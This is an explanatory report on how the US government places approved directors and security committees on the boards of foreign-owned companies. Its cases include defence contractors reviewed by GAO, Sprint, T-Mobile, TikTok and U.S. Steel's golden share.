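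The fourteenth company was an aerospace firm in which French, German and Italian interests held 49 percent. Any one of its four foreign directors could block 16 kinds of decision, including the annual budget, and any two could block another 11. No government-approved director sat on the board. Three approved outsiders served on a security committee instead, but the company's president chaired it, set the agenda and talked mostly about business. One of the three had represented a firm owned by the French government when it tried to buy another American defence contractor. He was supposed to protect the aerospace firm's secrets from the French government, which held 12.25 percent of the company.

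The 1996 report found that the agency's inspections of foreign-owned contractors hardly differed from those of American-owned ones and concentrated on matters such as document storage. Each inspector had about 70 facilities. The new guidelines of September 1994 did cover foreign ownership, but they would probably double the length of an inspection. The agency also had little power over a bad director. It was not a party to proxy agreements or voting trusts, and under an SSA it could force a change only by ending the agreement, which would stop all the company's classified work.

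GAO recommended that directors personally approve visits, interview a sample of the employees involved and supervise a yearly security inspection. It also recommended that they control the security officer's pay and employment, and resign if the department found that they had neglected these duties. The department preferred to educate and encourage them. GAO replied that some directors had already rejected such encouragement. At two companies, officials had suggested closer monitoring, and some directors refused outright, saying they had held important positions and that such detailed oversight was not their role.

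The present rules address some of these criticisms. For example, the chair of the Government Security Committee must now approve the choice of security officer, and the Department of Defense is a party to the proxy agreement at Leonardo DRS. The later audits give much less detail about directors, so it is harder to tell whether they have become more active.

### What the agency did not know

Auditors for GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) visited nine DSS field offices and studied 27 contractor files, again without a representative sample. The findings concern DSS, which depended on contractors to report their own foreign ties, using a form that did not ask when those ties had changed.

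Some contractors reported late or not at all. One waited 21 months to report a subcontract with a foreign entity. Another appointed a foreign national as its president, and DSS found out nine months later from the company's website. At a third, a foreign national had been on the board for 15 months before GAO's auditors noticed. Two newly acquired companies appeared to have operated without protective measures, one for two months and the other for at least six. Company officials said DSS had not suspended the companies' clearances.

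DSS could not say how many contractors were under protective measures, because it kept the records for SCAs and board resolutions on paper in its field offices. Some staff told the auditors that they lacked the training to follow complicated ownership structures and loans. Two staff members had not held the annual compliance meeting at a contractor they supervised. The meeting is one of the few regular occasions when the agency can question a company about how its board is working.

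The Department of Defense rejected seven of the GAO report's eight recommendations and accepted the eighth only in part. It argued that the auditors had shown no link between collecting more data and protecting secrets, and that a secret would be at risk only if a cleared American broke the law. GAO answered that information could also be at risk when nobody had identified the foreign nationals at a company, and that the agency was operating on "blind faith". The department was right that central records alone do not protect secrets, but it offered no evidence that its existing methods worked and would have struggled to produce any without such records.

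By 2018 the department had carried out 13 of GAO's 16 earlier recommendations on the industrial security programme. GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018) reports that DSS had improved how it identified contractors under possible foreign influence and was processing clearances faster. The weakness was now mainly a lack of capacity, and DSS had been unable to review security at about 60 percent of cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016. That figure covers all cleared facilities, which numbered more than 12,000 and were mostly American-owned. DSS gave high priority to reviewing those with foreign-influence agreements, so it probably missed a smaller share of foreign-owned contractors.

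DSS was also starting to test a new approach that would choose facilities for review based on the importance of their technology and the threats to it. GAO found that DSS had not determined who would do what or what resources it would need. GAO recommended that DSS do so, and DSS agreed.

### Can a director serve the owner and the state?

*The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018), by the law professor Andrew Verstein, is the fullest academic study of these boards. He used interviews, archives and freedom-of-information requests, and counted 393 companies with government-approved directors in 2015. At 76 of them, proxy holders had replaced all the owner's representatives. The other 317 had boards he calls "factionalized", with some directors looking after the owner's interests and others the government's.

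His main argument is that security agreements can raise costs, because they take away most of the shareholders' power to replace directors, which normally keeps directors honest and competent. Directors with little to fear from the owner may work less hard. They may also spend too much on security, since the owner pays for it and the government benefits. An owner who expects this will charge more for its products, so the government ends up bearing the cost.

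On a factionalized board, the inside directors are not allowed to see classified information, even when they need it to understand the company's risks. The outside directors see it and report to the agency. Verstein thinks this may make boardroom discussion less candid.

Verstein also shows how far the agency went in trying to settle the conflict of duties by contract. A 2015 DSS template stated that it overrode directors' duties under state law and allowed directors to fulfil those duties only in ways they believed to be in the national interest. Taken literally, this would require a director to accept a ruinous expense for a trivial gain in security. Verstein describes the duties as "purportedly" overridden, and the template is better evidence of what the agency wanted than of what a court would enforce.

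Much of the evidence for these drawbacks is anecdotal. People in the industry told Verstein about a retired senior officer on one board who could not use a laptop, and another whose private jargon only his assistant understood. A former senior DSS official could not recall any director being removed in five years. One director said his $2 billion company had spent $30 million to keep an unclassified contract from compromising its classified ones. A DSS official replied that breaking the rules would have cost the company $2 billion.

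The best cost figure comes from the bankruptcy of LTV, an American group. In 1992 the French state-controlled company Thomson-CSF agreed to pay $450 million for LTV's missile division. Thomson expected an SSA, but the US government pressed for a proxy agreement, and Thomson withdrew. The next offer was $385 million, so the dispute cost LTV's creditors at least $65 million. Verstein concedes that Thomson might have bid high because it hoped to pass on military secrets, in which case the lower price was worth accepting.

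Verstein also argues that trusted Americans on the boards of foreign-owned contractors can learn the business in peacetime and could take over in a war, a benefit that GAO did not examine. During the Second World War, the US government seized German-owned chemical companies and replaced their managers. At General Dyestuff, it removed 80 percent of the board, including the president, Ernst Halbach, whom it considered a front for the enemy. The new managers did not understand the business, and the government soon brought Halbach back as a consultant and paid him more than the chief executive.

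GAO's 1996 findings count against this last argument, at least for the companies it examined, because a director who attends four meetings a year and takes a prearranged tour is unlikely to learn how to run a missile factory.

GAO's findings also complicate Verstein's worry that directors are too independent of the owner, because GAO mostly found directors who left the owner and management alone. The rules had changed by the time Verstein wrote. The SSAs that GAO reviewed let an owner replace any director for any reason, whereas removal later needed the agency's consent. Protection from dismissal may have given good directors more confidence, but it doesn't make an idle director work harder. Verstein also notes that owners can influence directors without threatening to dismiss them. For example, a director who wants seats on other boards has reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

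GAO's findings at the 14 companies suggest that one person can serve both sides, with some qualifications. GAO saw apparent conflicts of interest at four of the companies, mostly where an overseer also earned money from the company as its chief executive or a consultant, or had worked for the foreign side. Banning such ties removes much of that problem. Inattention, which can occur without any conflict of interest, was more common.

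### Why success is hard to measure

In the late 1980s, an allied country's intelligence service recruited agents at the European offices of three American electronics and computer firms, apparently to steal technology for a struggling company at home. That company also owned an American contractor that had a proxy agreement and access to Top Secret information. GAO, which does not name the country, does not report any theft from the contractor. The proxy holders may have prevented one, but it may also be that the European offices were easier targets, the contractor had nothing the spies wanted, or a theft went unnoticed.

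Officials in 1990 knew of no leaks, which is also weak evidence that there were none. To use invented numbers, suppose each of the 20 SSA companies had a 10 percent chance of a leak and the government discovered a quarter of leaks. There would be two leaks on average, but the chance that officials would know of none would be about 60 percent. GAO warned that companies targeted by foreign intelligence services may never find out.

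Even if there were no leaks, the board would be only one possible reason, because the same companies also have security officers, cleared staff, separate computer networks and government inspections. Verstein makes this point about inspection results. In fiscal year 2014, 19 percent of foreign-owned contractors with these agreements earned a "commendable" rating, against 17 percent of all defence contractors in 2012. That might be because DSS watched them more closely, or because companies with good security were more willing to accept the agreements in the first place. In a 2011 comparison, however, companies under FOCI did worse, with 1.7 percent receiving one of the two lowest ratings, against 0.7 percent of the rest. That could also be because DSS inspected them more closely and so found more faults.

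Better evidence would isolate the effect of the directors' work. The agency could record each time a director refused or changed a proposal, as the outside directors did when they backed the security officer. It could also compare similar companies with active and passive directors, and run exercises in which the parent company makes an improper request, to test whether the request reaches the board.

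## Sprint and TikTok: security directors under foreign-investment agreements

Some American companies matter to national security even if they do no classified work, because they run telephone networks or hold personal data on millions of people. When a foreign investor wants to buy one, CFIUS can approve the deal on the condition that the companies sign a national security agreement with several government departments. Many of these agreements require a security director, as Lawfare, a website about national security law, noted when the Japanese group SoftBank was buying the mobile operator Sprint.

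A security director is a board member who oversees the company's compliance with its foreign-investment agreement. The government departments that signed the agreement approve security directors, just as the government approves outside directors at foreign-owned defence contractors. Security directors are typically US citizens who are independent of the company and can hold a security clearance. Their powers vary between agreements, and CFIUS usually keeps the details confidential, but a regulator published the text of one agreement from 2003.

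### Global Crossing in 2003

Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, wanted to invest in Global Crossing, a bankrupt company whose 99,000-mile fibre-optic network carried some US government traffic. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2003), the Department of Defense and the FBI reportedly feared that Hutchison might have ties to the Chinese government. Hutchison offered to put four government-approved US citizens on a board of ten, but its bid still failed. Singapore Technologies Telemedia (ST Telemedia) went ahead without Hutchison and agreed to take 61.5 percent of the company for $250 million. The government of Singapore ultimately owned ST Telemedia, so US officials evidently cared more about which state was behind the buyer than about state ownership.

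The deal also needed consent from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American telecoms networks. According to the FCC's decision, government agencies asked it to wait until they had resolved their security concerns. The FBI and the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security then negotiated an agreement with the companies, which is included in the decision's appendices. The agencies promised not to oppose the sale if the FCC made compliance with the agreement a condition of its approval.

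Half of the directors ST Telemedia nominated had to be security directors. They had to be independent US citizens who held a security clearance or would apply for one, and any of the four agencies could reject a candidate within 30 days. The security directors alone made up the board's security committee, which received reports from the company's head of security and summaries of outside audits.

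Sprint needed a security director's approval before it bought or upgraded routers, switches, servers or the software that ran the network. This gave the directors a chance to block suspect equipment before installation. Sprint could negotiate with the Department of Homeland Security for a simpler procedure for harmless purchases. One security director's approval was enough, so managers who expected a refusal from one could try another.

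The board could not meet on anything that affected the agreement unless at least one security director attended. The only exception was for emergencies when every security director's seat was vacant, in which case the company's security officer had to attend.

Telephone companies also carry out wiretaps for the police and the FBI, so some of their staff know whose calls the government is listening to. A foreign intelligence service could use that knowledge to warn its agents. The agreement barred the security officer from sharing this information with almost anyone else in the company, including the officer's superiors, but security directors could receive it when their duties required it.

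Shareholders could remove a security director, but the removal took effect only once the company had found a successor the agencies did not object to. In an urgent case, the company could suspend a director while it waited for the agencies to approve the removal.

The agreement also gave the directors and the government sources of information other than senior management. Every year the company had to pay for an audit by a firm the agencies had approved. The auditors could read board minutes, test firewalls, interview employees in confidence and inspect network centres without warning. Government officials could visit any part of the American network on 30 minutes' notice. The company had to report a suspected breach within ten days, and employees could take a complaint straight to a security director without fear of punishment.

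Global Crossing's new board, which took office in December 2003, included former US defence officials, according to Converge Digest's *Former U.S. Defense Officials Named to Global Crossing's New Board* (2003).

### An admiral on Sprint's board

SoftBank agreed to buy control of Sprint in October 2012, originally for $20.1 billion for 70 percent of the company, according to the technology magazine eWeek. The Benton Institute's *Former Joint Chiefs Chairman to Join Board of Sprint* reports that some congressional leaders were concerned about SoftBank's ties to Chinese telecoms companies. In May 2013 CFIUS cleared the deal after the two companies signed a national security agreement with the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security. The merger closed on 10 July, according to a later filing by Sprint.

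eWeek reported that the departments would appoint the security director themselves. The Washington Times (2013) and Connectivity Business described a power to approve the companies' choice, and Sprint's own filings support them.

The companies chose Michael Mullen, a retired admiral who until 2011 had held the most senior post in the US armed forces, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Sprint's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2017) lists him both as an independent director and as a SoftBank designee. SoftBank owned about 83 percent of the shares by then and could elect the whole board, so Mullen needed the foreign owner's votes as well as the departments' approval.

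He was one of eight directors, and his most important role was probably heading the board's Government Security Committee. Shortly before the agreement, The Wall Street Journal reported that this committee would have four members, all subject to government approval (cited in International Business Times, *Softbank's Sprint Takeover Clears Security Hurdle In Deal With US*). The newspaper also reported that the government would be able to veto Sprint's equipment purchases (cited in Zeman, 2013, *Sprint Strikes Security Deal with Government*).

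Sprint was also trying to take over Clearwire, a wireless company that used equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. If Sprint gained control of Clearwire, the departments would have a one-time right to make it remove certain equipment from Clearwire's network by the end of 2016.

DISH Network, which was making a rival bid for Sprint, argued that the security director would be little help against cyberattacks, because "hacking on the ground is not often detected in the boardroom". DISH had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was largely right, because a director learns of an intrusion only if somebody in the company notices and reports it. The right to remove equipment protects the network even from an attack that nobody would have noticed.

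### The T-Mobile penalty

Sprint later merged with T-Mobile, whose majority owner is the German company Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile signed its own national security agreement in 2018 in connection with the merger. On 14 August 2024, CFIUS disclosed that it had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking the agreement, the largest penalty in the committee's history. CFIUS named T-Mobile although it normally withheld the names of companies it fined, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024).

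CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile had not taken appropriate measures to prevent unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. The company had also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit any damage. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

T-Mobile gave a milder account, blaming technical problems during its integration with Sprint that it said had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests. According to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024), the company insisted that the data had never left the law enforcement community and that it had reported the problem "in a timely manner", though CFIUS disagreed about the timing.

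CFIUS did not say who discovered the unauthorised access, and its summary of the case mentions no director. T-Mobile announced in *Letitia A. Long Appointed to T‑Mobile US Board of Directors* (2021) that Long, a former head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, had become its National Security Director on 22 June 2021. That was in the last month of the period for which CFIUS found violations, so she could hardly have prevented most of them. If anyone at board level noticed the problem earlier, they did not get every incident reported to CFIUS on time. The case offers no evidence that a security director either caught or ignored the breaches.

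Another penalty from 2024 shows how owners can disable the arrangement. CFIUS fined a company, which it did not name, $8.5 million after the majority shareholders organised the removal of all its independent directors, leaving it with no security director and no working security committee. Global Crossing's agreement guarded against this by delaying a security director's removal until the agencies had accepted a successor, but owners who are willing to break an agreement may break that clause too. CFIUS was also investigating whether the company had improperly transferred intellectual property to third parties, which a fine could not undo.

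### TikTok's offer

TikTok is a video app with about 170 million monthly users in the United States. Much of what each user sees depends on a recommendation engine, software that ranks videos by their likely appeal to that user. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024) that ByteDance, TikTok's China-based parent, originally developed the engine's code.

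The US government feared that China could use the app to collect data on Americans or secretly manipulate what they watched. In August 2020, CFIUS concluded that TikTok could not sufficiently reduce the risks, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind the American service. TikTok challenged the order, but in February 2021 the court put the case on hold at both sides' request so that they could negotiate. The two sides had at least 14 meetings or calls over the next two years, and the government held long technical discussions with Oracle, an American software and cloud-computing company.

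TikTok submitted its last draft of a national security agreement in August 2022. Its main terms were:

- A separate American subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would operate independently of ByteDance. The government would have to approve its key managers.
- ByteDance could not receive American users' protected data, such as passwords and other personal information, except under strict access rules. TikTok could still send ByteDance public posts, some specified types of data and encrypted contact details.
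- Oracle would inspect TikTok's source code, including the recommendation engine, and complete its first review within 180 days.
- The government could order a temporary shutdown of the American service if TikTok used code that Oracle had not reviewed or broke the rules on protected data.

TikTok offered much more than a single security director. Oracle's engineers could examine the product itself, and TikTok would probably have feared a shutdown more than a fine. TikTok carried out some of the measures without waiting for the government to agree, including moving the American platform to Oracle's cloud and giving Oracle full access to the source code.

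### Why the government rejected it

The government's most basic objection was that ByteDance would keep too much control. Its executives could still direct the American business, and some data would still go to China. TikTok's own witnesses told the court that ByteDance would remain "completely in control of developing the Source Code", including the recommendation engine. ByteDance's engineers would have written and updated the product for which the approved American managers were responsible.

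This was a harder problem than Clearwire's equipment. Sprint could replace suspect network equipment with another manufacturer's and still offer the same service, but TikTok's recommendation engine was central to its service, and ByteDance's staff in the United States and China kept changing it.

Officials also doubted that Oracle, even with its considerable resources, could review the code well enough. TikTok replied that Oracle could use standard industry methods to speed up the review. But officials thought that China could exert influence through TikTok's ordinary commercial features even if Oracle verified every line of code.

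One such feature, which TikTok calls "heating", lets staff promote selected videos. A manager might promote clips about holidays in China because they attract advertisers, or because a Chinese official wants more Americans to see them. The software would do the same thing in both cases, so a code review could not reveal the manager's reason. TikTok had American reviewers for videos promoted in the United States, and the data security subsidiary had to approve them. The government predicted that the subsidiary's staff would not resist pressure from China even if they knew about it.

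The government also thought it lacked the visibility and resources to monitor compliance, and therefore to deter violations. This weakened its power to shut the service down, which it could use only for specified breaches that it first had to discover. It could not use the power simply because its intelligence agencies judged that the risk had increased. TikTok called the power a "kill switch" and claimed that no CFIUS agreement had ever included a remedy of such magnitude.

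A protected subsidiary can also fail simply because the company never puts the sensitive assets under its directors' control. In a separate case in 2024, CFIUS imposed an $18 million penalty after the parties to an acquisition failed to transfer certain sensitive assets to the subsidiary that was supposed to hold them. The foreign buyer could have gained access to the assets, and it agreed to give up its stake in the subsidiary.

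### What the court decided

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment because the government could have accepted the draft agreement, which was less restrictive.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument on 6 December 2024. It treated the disputes about Oracle's review, the subsidiary's independence and the shutdown power as matters of judgement, on which courts should respect the government's view of national security. The judges did not test whether Oracle could find a hidden change in the code, and wrote that the result would be the same even if they resolved every supposed factual dispute in TikTok's favour.

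The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, but it had information that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content elsewhere in response to Chinese demands. The court noted that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction, and it found the government's prediction reasonable. The ruling is good authority that the government was entitled to refuse the agreement, but much weaker evidence that the agreement would have failed.

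Chief Judge Srinivasan reached the same result under a less demanding constitutional test, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

The D.C. Circuit also noted that the agreement might itself have raised First Amendment questions, because a shutdown power and continuing oversight would have involved the US government in the daily operation of a major communications platform. A sale would avoid this problem, since the new owner could show users the same videos. The objection is weaker for a company that makes radar equipment or runs a telephone network, because its managers do not choose what the public watches.

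### What a security director would need to know

Suppose a company like TikTok has a security director, a retired general with an excellent record. ByteDance's engineers send an update to the recommendation engine and explain that it will get people to watch for longer. The general can refuse the update but needs a reason to do so.

Outside engineers could read the new code for hidden functions, but they would also have to confirm that the company's servers were running the same code. They would have to test how the engine behaved, too. Its machine-learning models learn to rank videos from data on what people watch, so two engines with the same code can rank videos differently if they have learned from different data.

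The general could not do any of this personally. Oracle would have provided a second group of engineers who did not work for ByteDance, which is an advantage over a director who hears only from management. But those engineers would still have needed access to the running system, records that ByteDance could not alter, and enough time to finish their review before the next update.

How well the review has to work depends on what the foreign government wants. Suppose, hypothetically, that the reviewers catch nine out of ten hidden changes. If someone tries ten times, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one change gets through, but the reviewers are almost certain to catch at least one. A company that wants to keep its American business would be foolish to risk being caught. If the reviewers catch only one in ten, their chance of catching any of the ten falls to about 65 percent,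 and at least one change is almost certain to get through.

Even the better reviewers might not deter a government that was saving the app for a crisis. The Department of Justice (2024) argued in its brief that China would have an incentive to exploit TikTok at moments of extreme importance. A single attempt would then have a 10 percent chance of success, and China might be willing to lose the American business for that chance. A security director would need a way to stop the update before it took effect, because proving the manipulation a month later would be too late.

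### The joint venture

TikTok avoided a permanent ban through a change of ownership. After the executive branch delayed enforcing the law, the parties agreed to put TikTok's American operations into a joint venture with majority-American ownership (Wang and Lee, 2026, *The Exception That Persists*).

American owners with a majority of the votes can normally choose most of the directors and replace managers who take orders from a foreign parent. This goes further than the 2022 draft, which would have left the subsidiary under ByteDance's ownership, but it does not make the recommendation engine easier to inspect. If ByteDance's engineers continue to write the code, the venture's directors will face much the same difficulty as the general. The directors can get answers from the venture's own engineers if those engineers can rebuild the engine, retrain its models and run it without ByteDance's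 help.

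## U.S. Steel: a presidential golden share and a government director

In June 2025 the US government let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in return for a single share with no economic value. This Class G share entitles the government to appoint and remove one director, and the company's charter also lists decisions that need the President's consent. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* calls it the first golden share the US government has held.

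The government's power to choose a U.S. Steel director itself is also unusual. At Sprint, the companies proposed a security director and government departments approved the choice. In Morrison Foerster's *Between the Lines of the U.S. Steel Golden Share* (2025), the lawyer James Brower calls a direct federal right of appointment "extremely rare", though CFIUS had occasionally used something similar.

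### From prohibition to golden share

In December 2023, Nippon Steel announced an offer of $55 a share for U.S. Steel, 40 percent above the market price and nearly 60 percent above an earlier offer from the American steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs. U.S. Steel's shareholders approved the sale in April 2024. But the United Steelworkers union wanted the company to stay American-owned, and Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump all opposed the deal during the election campaign.

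CFIUS found that the acquisition threatened national security, but its members could not agree on a remedy and left the decision to Biden. He prohibited the sale on 3 January 2025. The two companies sued, and Japan's prime minister and some Republicans in Congress lobbied Trump, who ordered a fresh review in April. Cooley, Carone and Liu, three lawyers at the firm Weil, write in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* that no president had previously reopened a CFIUS review that a predecessor had closed.

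In his order of 13 June 2025, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, Trump affirmed Biden's finding of a threat but concluded that conditions could reduce the threat sufficiently. The order still prohibits the acquisition unless the companies sign a national security agreement and continue to comply with it. They signed, and the sale closed on 18 June.

The agreement is confidential, but the companies published a summary. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) lists the agreement's main terms. Nippon Steel promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028 and not to interfere if U.S. Steel seeks protection from imports under American trade law. US citizens must hold a majority of the board seats and the key management posts, including chief executive.

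### What needs consent

U.S. Steel had to file its new charter with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the vetoes are public. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the article that lists them:

| Decision that needs consent | End date |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois | 18 June 2027 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other listed production site | 18 June 2035 |
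| Cutting employees' base salaries | 18 June 2030 |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying the promised investments | None |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal domicile abroad | None |
| Buying a significant US business that competes with the company or its suppliers | None |
| Departing from the government's recommendations on trade cases | None |
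| Selling steel on the spot market at an average of less than 85 percent of a published price index over six months | None |
| Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government, with exceptions for commercial loans and for research in Japan | None |
| Materially changing where the company gets its raw materials and steel in the United States, unless the change is meant to benefit the company or its customers | None |
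| Amending the charter, except as the security agreement provides | None |

The share is perpetual, but its ban on closing plants without permission, which protects jobs, ends after June 2035. Until then, the ban has exceptions for "temporary idling" and for events beyond the company's control. The company will still need permission to change its name after the ban ends.

The companies' summary also mentions a veto over moving production or jobs abroad. The charter has no separate clause on this, so the power may come from the confidential agreement or from the ban on closing plants.

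Some of the vetoes are narrower than they sound. The clause that Techdirt describes as a veto over executive pay only stops the company from cutting base salaries. The pricing clause sets a minimum price for spot sales, which are one-off sales at current market prices. In June 2025 hot-rolled steel coil cost about $865 a short ton. If that were the six-month average, U.S. Steel's spot sales could not average less than about $735. According to S&P Global (2025), spot sales made up 24 percent of the company's flat-rolled sales and 44 percent of sales at its smaller, newer mills, and spot prices already tended to follow an index. The clause would therefore rarely matter, and when it did, it would protect rival steelmakers at the expense of companies that buy steel.

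The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* identifies this text as the fifth version of the charter. The company had a sixth version by November 2025, so some terms may have changed.

### Trump's consent and his successors'

While Trump is President, the charter requires the company to get the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". At any other time, the company needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. A later president would therefore have no consent right of his own, although the White House told the press that the share belonged "to whoever the president is", according to Euronews (2025).

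The practical difference may be small. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, told S&P Global that the departments answer to the President in any case, though he considered Trump's direct role unique. But a later president would need written consent from two departments, which involves more people and leaves more records than a decision by the president alone.

The charter also bars certain people from acting as Trump's designee, including anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that held shares in U.S. Steel. In February 2025, Ancora had called for the removal of U.S. Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, and his team. The charter excludes by name Ancora's chief executive and Alan Kestenbaum, the steel executive Ancora wanted to bring in. U.S. Steel's managers were evidently worried that their opponents might persuade the President to let them use his vetoes.

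### An "independent" director from the Commerce Department

Nippon Steel's *U. S. Steel Announces Board of Directors* (2025) lists seven directors at the end of July 2025. Three were Nippon Steel executives, one was Burritt, and three were independent Americans: a former head of AT&T's communications business, a former head of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and a retired admiral. It was unclear at the time whether Trump had chosen any of them.

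Trump used his right of appointment on 20 November, naming two Commerce Department officials in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025). William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary for International Trade, became his designee and could exercise the consent rights. David Shapiro, chief counsel of the department's Investment Accelerator, became the Class G director. Both keep these roles only while they work for the government, and Trump can replace them sooner.

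The companies call the government's appointee an "independent director" in their summary of the agreement. Shapiro is not independent of the government, though he may well be independent of U.S. Steel's managers and of Nippon Steel, which is what the term usually means in American boardrooms and roughly what DCSA means when it requires disinterested outside directors. An outside director at a defence contractor is a private citizen whom an agency has approved, whereas Shapiro would lose his seat if he stopped working for the government or if Trump wanted someone else.

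This makes his legal position awkward. Under the *Guilbeau* ruling, he owes his duty to the company and the owners with an economic stake in it. Nippon Steel is the only such owner of U.S. Steel, since the Class G share pays no dividends. A serving American official would therefore owe loyalty to a company run for a Japanese shareholder's profit, while answering to the Commerce Secretary in his main job.

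Burritt does not seem troubled by this. In a January 2026 interview, CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, he said that the company had a "fiduciary duty to national security" as well as one to Nippon Steel. Strictly speaking, the duty to national security is contractual. Directors can honour it without betraying Nippon Steel, because Nippon Steel accepted the agreement and could lose U.S. Steel by breaking it. The conflict returns when the government dislikes a choice that the agreement allows.

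Kimmitt, who owes no duty to U.S. Steel, can refuse consent on the government's behalf. Because the vetoes are separate from Shapiro's role, Shapiro never has to vote against the company's interests to protect the government's. Mayer Brown recommends that private investors also keep their veto rights separate from their directors.

Shapiro's own vote probably has little influence, since he would be one of eight directors if he joined the July board and nobody left. He is more useful as a source of information. The agreement requires a Government Security Committee of three independent directors, who supervise compliance, approve important decisions on trade measures and report to both the board and the government. Nippon Steel chooses two independent directors, whom CFIUS can reject, so the government's appointee would seem to be the third member. But three independent directors were already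 on the board when Shapiro arrived, so he may not be on the committee.

Information seems to reach the government. According to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*, from June 2026, a member of U.S. Steel's board reports directly to Lutnick. The article also lists Shapiro as a recipient of the reports, presumably by mistake, since he is the board member. Burritt called Shapiro helpful.

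### What happened at Granite City

U.S. Steel first clashed with the government over a plant closure less than three months after the sale. The furnaces at Granite City had apparently been idle since 2023, but about 800 people still processed steel slabs there that the company supplied. In early September 2025, the company told them it would stop operations in November but keep paying them.

According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Paoli (2025), *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, Lutnick heard of the plan, called Burritt and said he would not allow the shutdown and that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision on 19 September. A spokesperson promised that Granite City would receive slabs "indefinitely", according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025).

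Many reports described this as a presidential veto, and the *Harvard Law Review* comment states that the administration exercised its right to veto the closure. But Burritt told CBS News in January 2026 that Trump had not vetoed anything, and that the company had since restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because demand had risen. When a reporter asked Lutnick in June whether the government had used its golden share or influenced the company indirectly, he answered "a little bit", but then indicated that the government had not needed to use the share.

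These accounts can all be broadly true. Under the charter, the company needs the President's written consent to close a plant, so he can keep it open without issuing a veto. A formal refusal would normally follow a request from the company. The accounts describe a telephone call backed by a threat to use the share, after which the company gave way. None of them mentions a request or a written refusal.

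The comment's claim of a formal veto is therefore overstated. Its sources are a newspaper article about the *Journal*'s report and Lutnick's 11 September television interview, which took place eight days before the company reversed its decision. Burritt's denial is probably correct about the procedure, but it leaves out the threat. He had an interest in presenting U.S. Steel as making its own decisions, and he conceded in the same interview that "we would have to get approval to close a plant".

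The threat could be as effective as a veto, because once Burritt knew that Trump would withhold consent, he had little reason to ask for it. The company might have argued that it was only idling the plant temporarily, which the charter allows. But a dispute with Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, would have been risky even without a golden share, because his department enforces the tariffs on imported steel that Burritt calls a "game changer" for his company.

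The government could learn of the plan without a director, because the company had announced it to 800 workers. Trump appointed Shapiro two months later. A director is more likely to matter for decisions that outsiders cannot see, such as an unannounced delay to an investment.

The call's long-term effect is unclear. It kept the plant operating that autumn, but rising demand might have led the company to reopen it later anyway. The veto over Granite City expires in June 2027, and Burritt has said that the company can't guarantee its plants will stay open.

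Lutnick describes the arrangement as "noses in, fingers out", meaning that the government watches the company but lets it run its business. He also said that companies naturally maximise profit while the government wants to "maximize mission", and that when U.S. Steel considers cuts, his officials talk to it about ways to grow. Such conversations can change a company's plans without a recorded veto.

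### The union contract

The United Steelworkers had opposed the takeover and the golden share. The union feared that Nippon Steel would move work from union plants in Pennsylvania to non-union plants in Arkansas, which the share does not prevent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*. The vetoes protect U.S. production and the listed sites, but they do not guarantee any site a particular amount of work.

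The union's contract with U.S. Steel was due to expire on 1 September 2026. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law article, includes several experts' views on how the share might affect the negotiations. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, thought the share helped the union because it already had some job protections that it would otherwise have had to bargain for. He also called the share a "wild card" because its value depended on a president who might not support unions. Lee Howard Adler of Cornell University thought the restrictions slowed the talks by making it harder for the company to work out what it could afford.

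The share also gave the President some responsibility for the result. *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* (Noah, 2026) argued that it put Trump in a difficult position. A president who can forbid plant closures and pay cuts will find it hard to tell steelworkers that their dispute with the company doesn't concern him.

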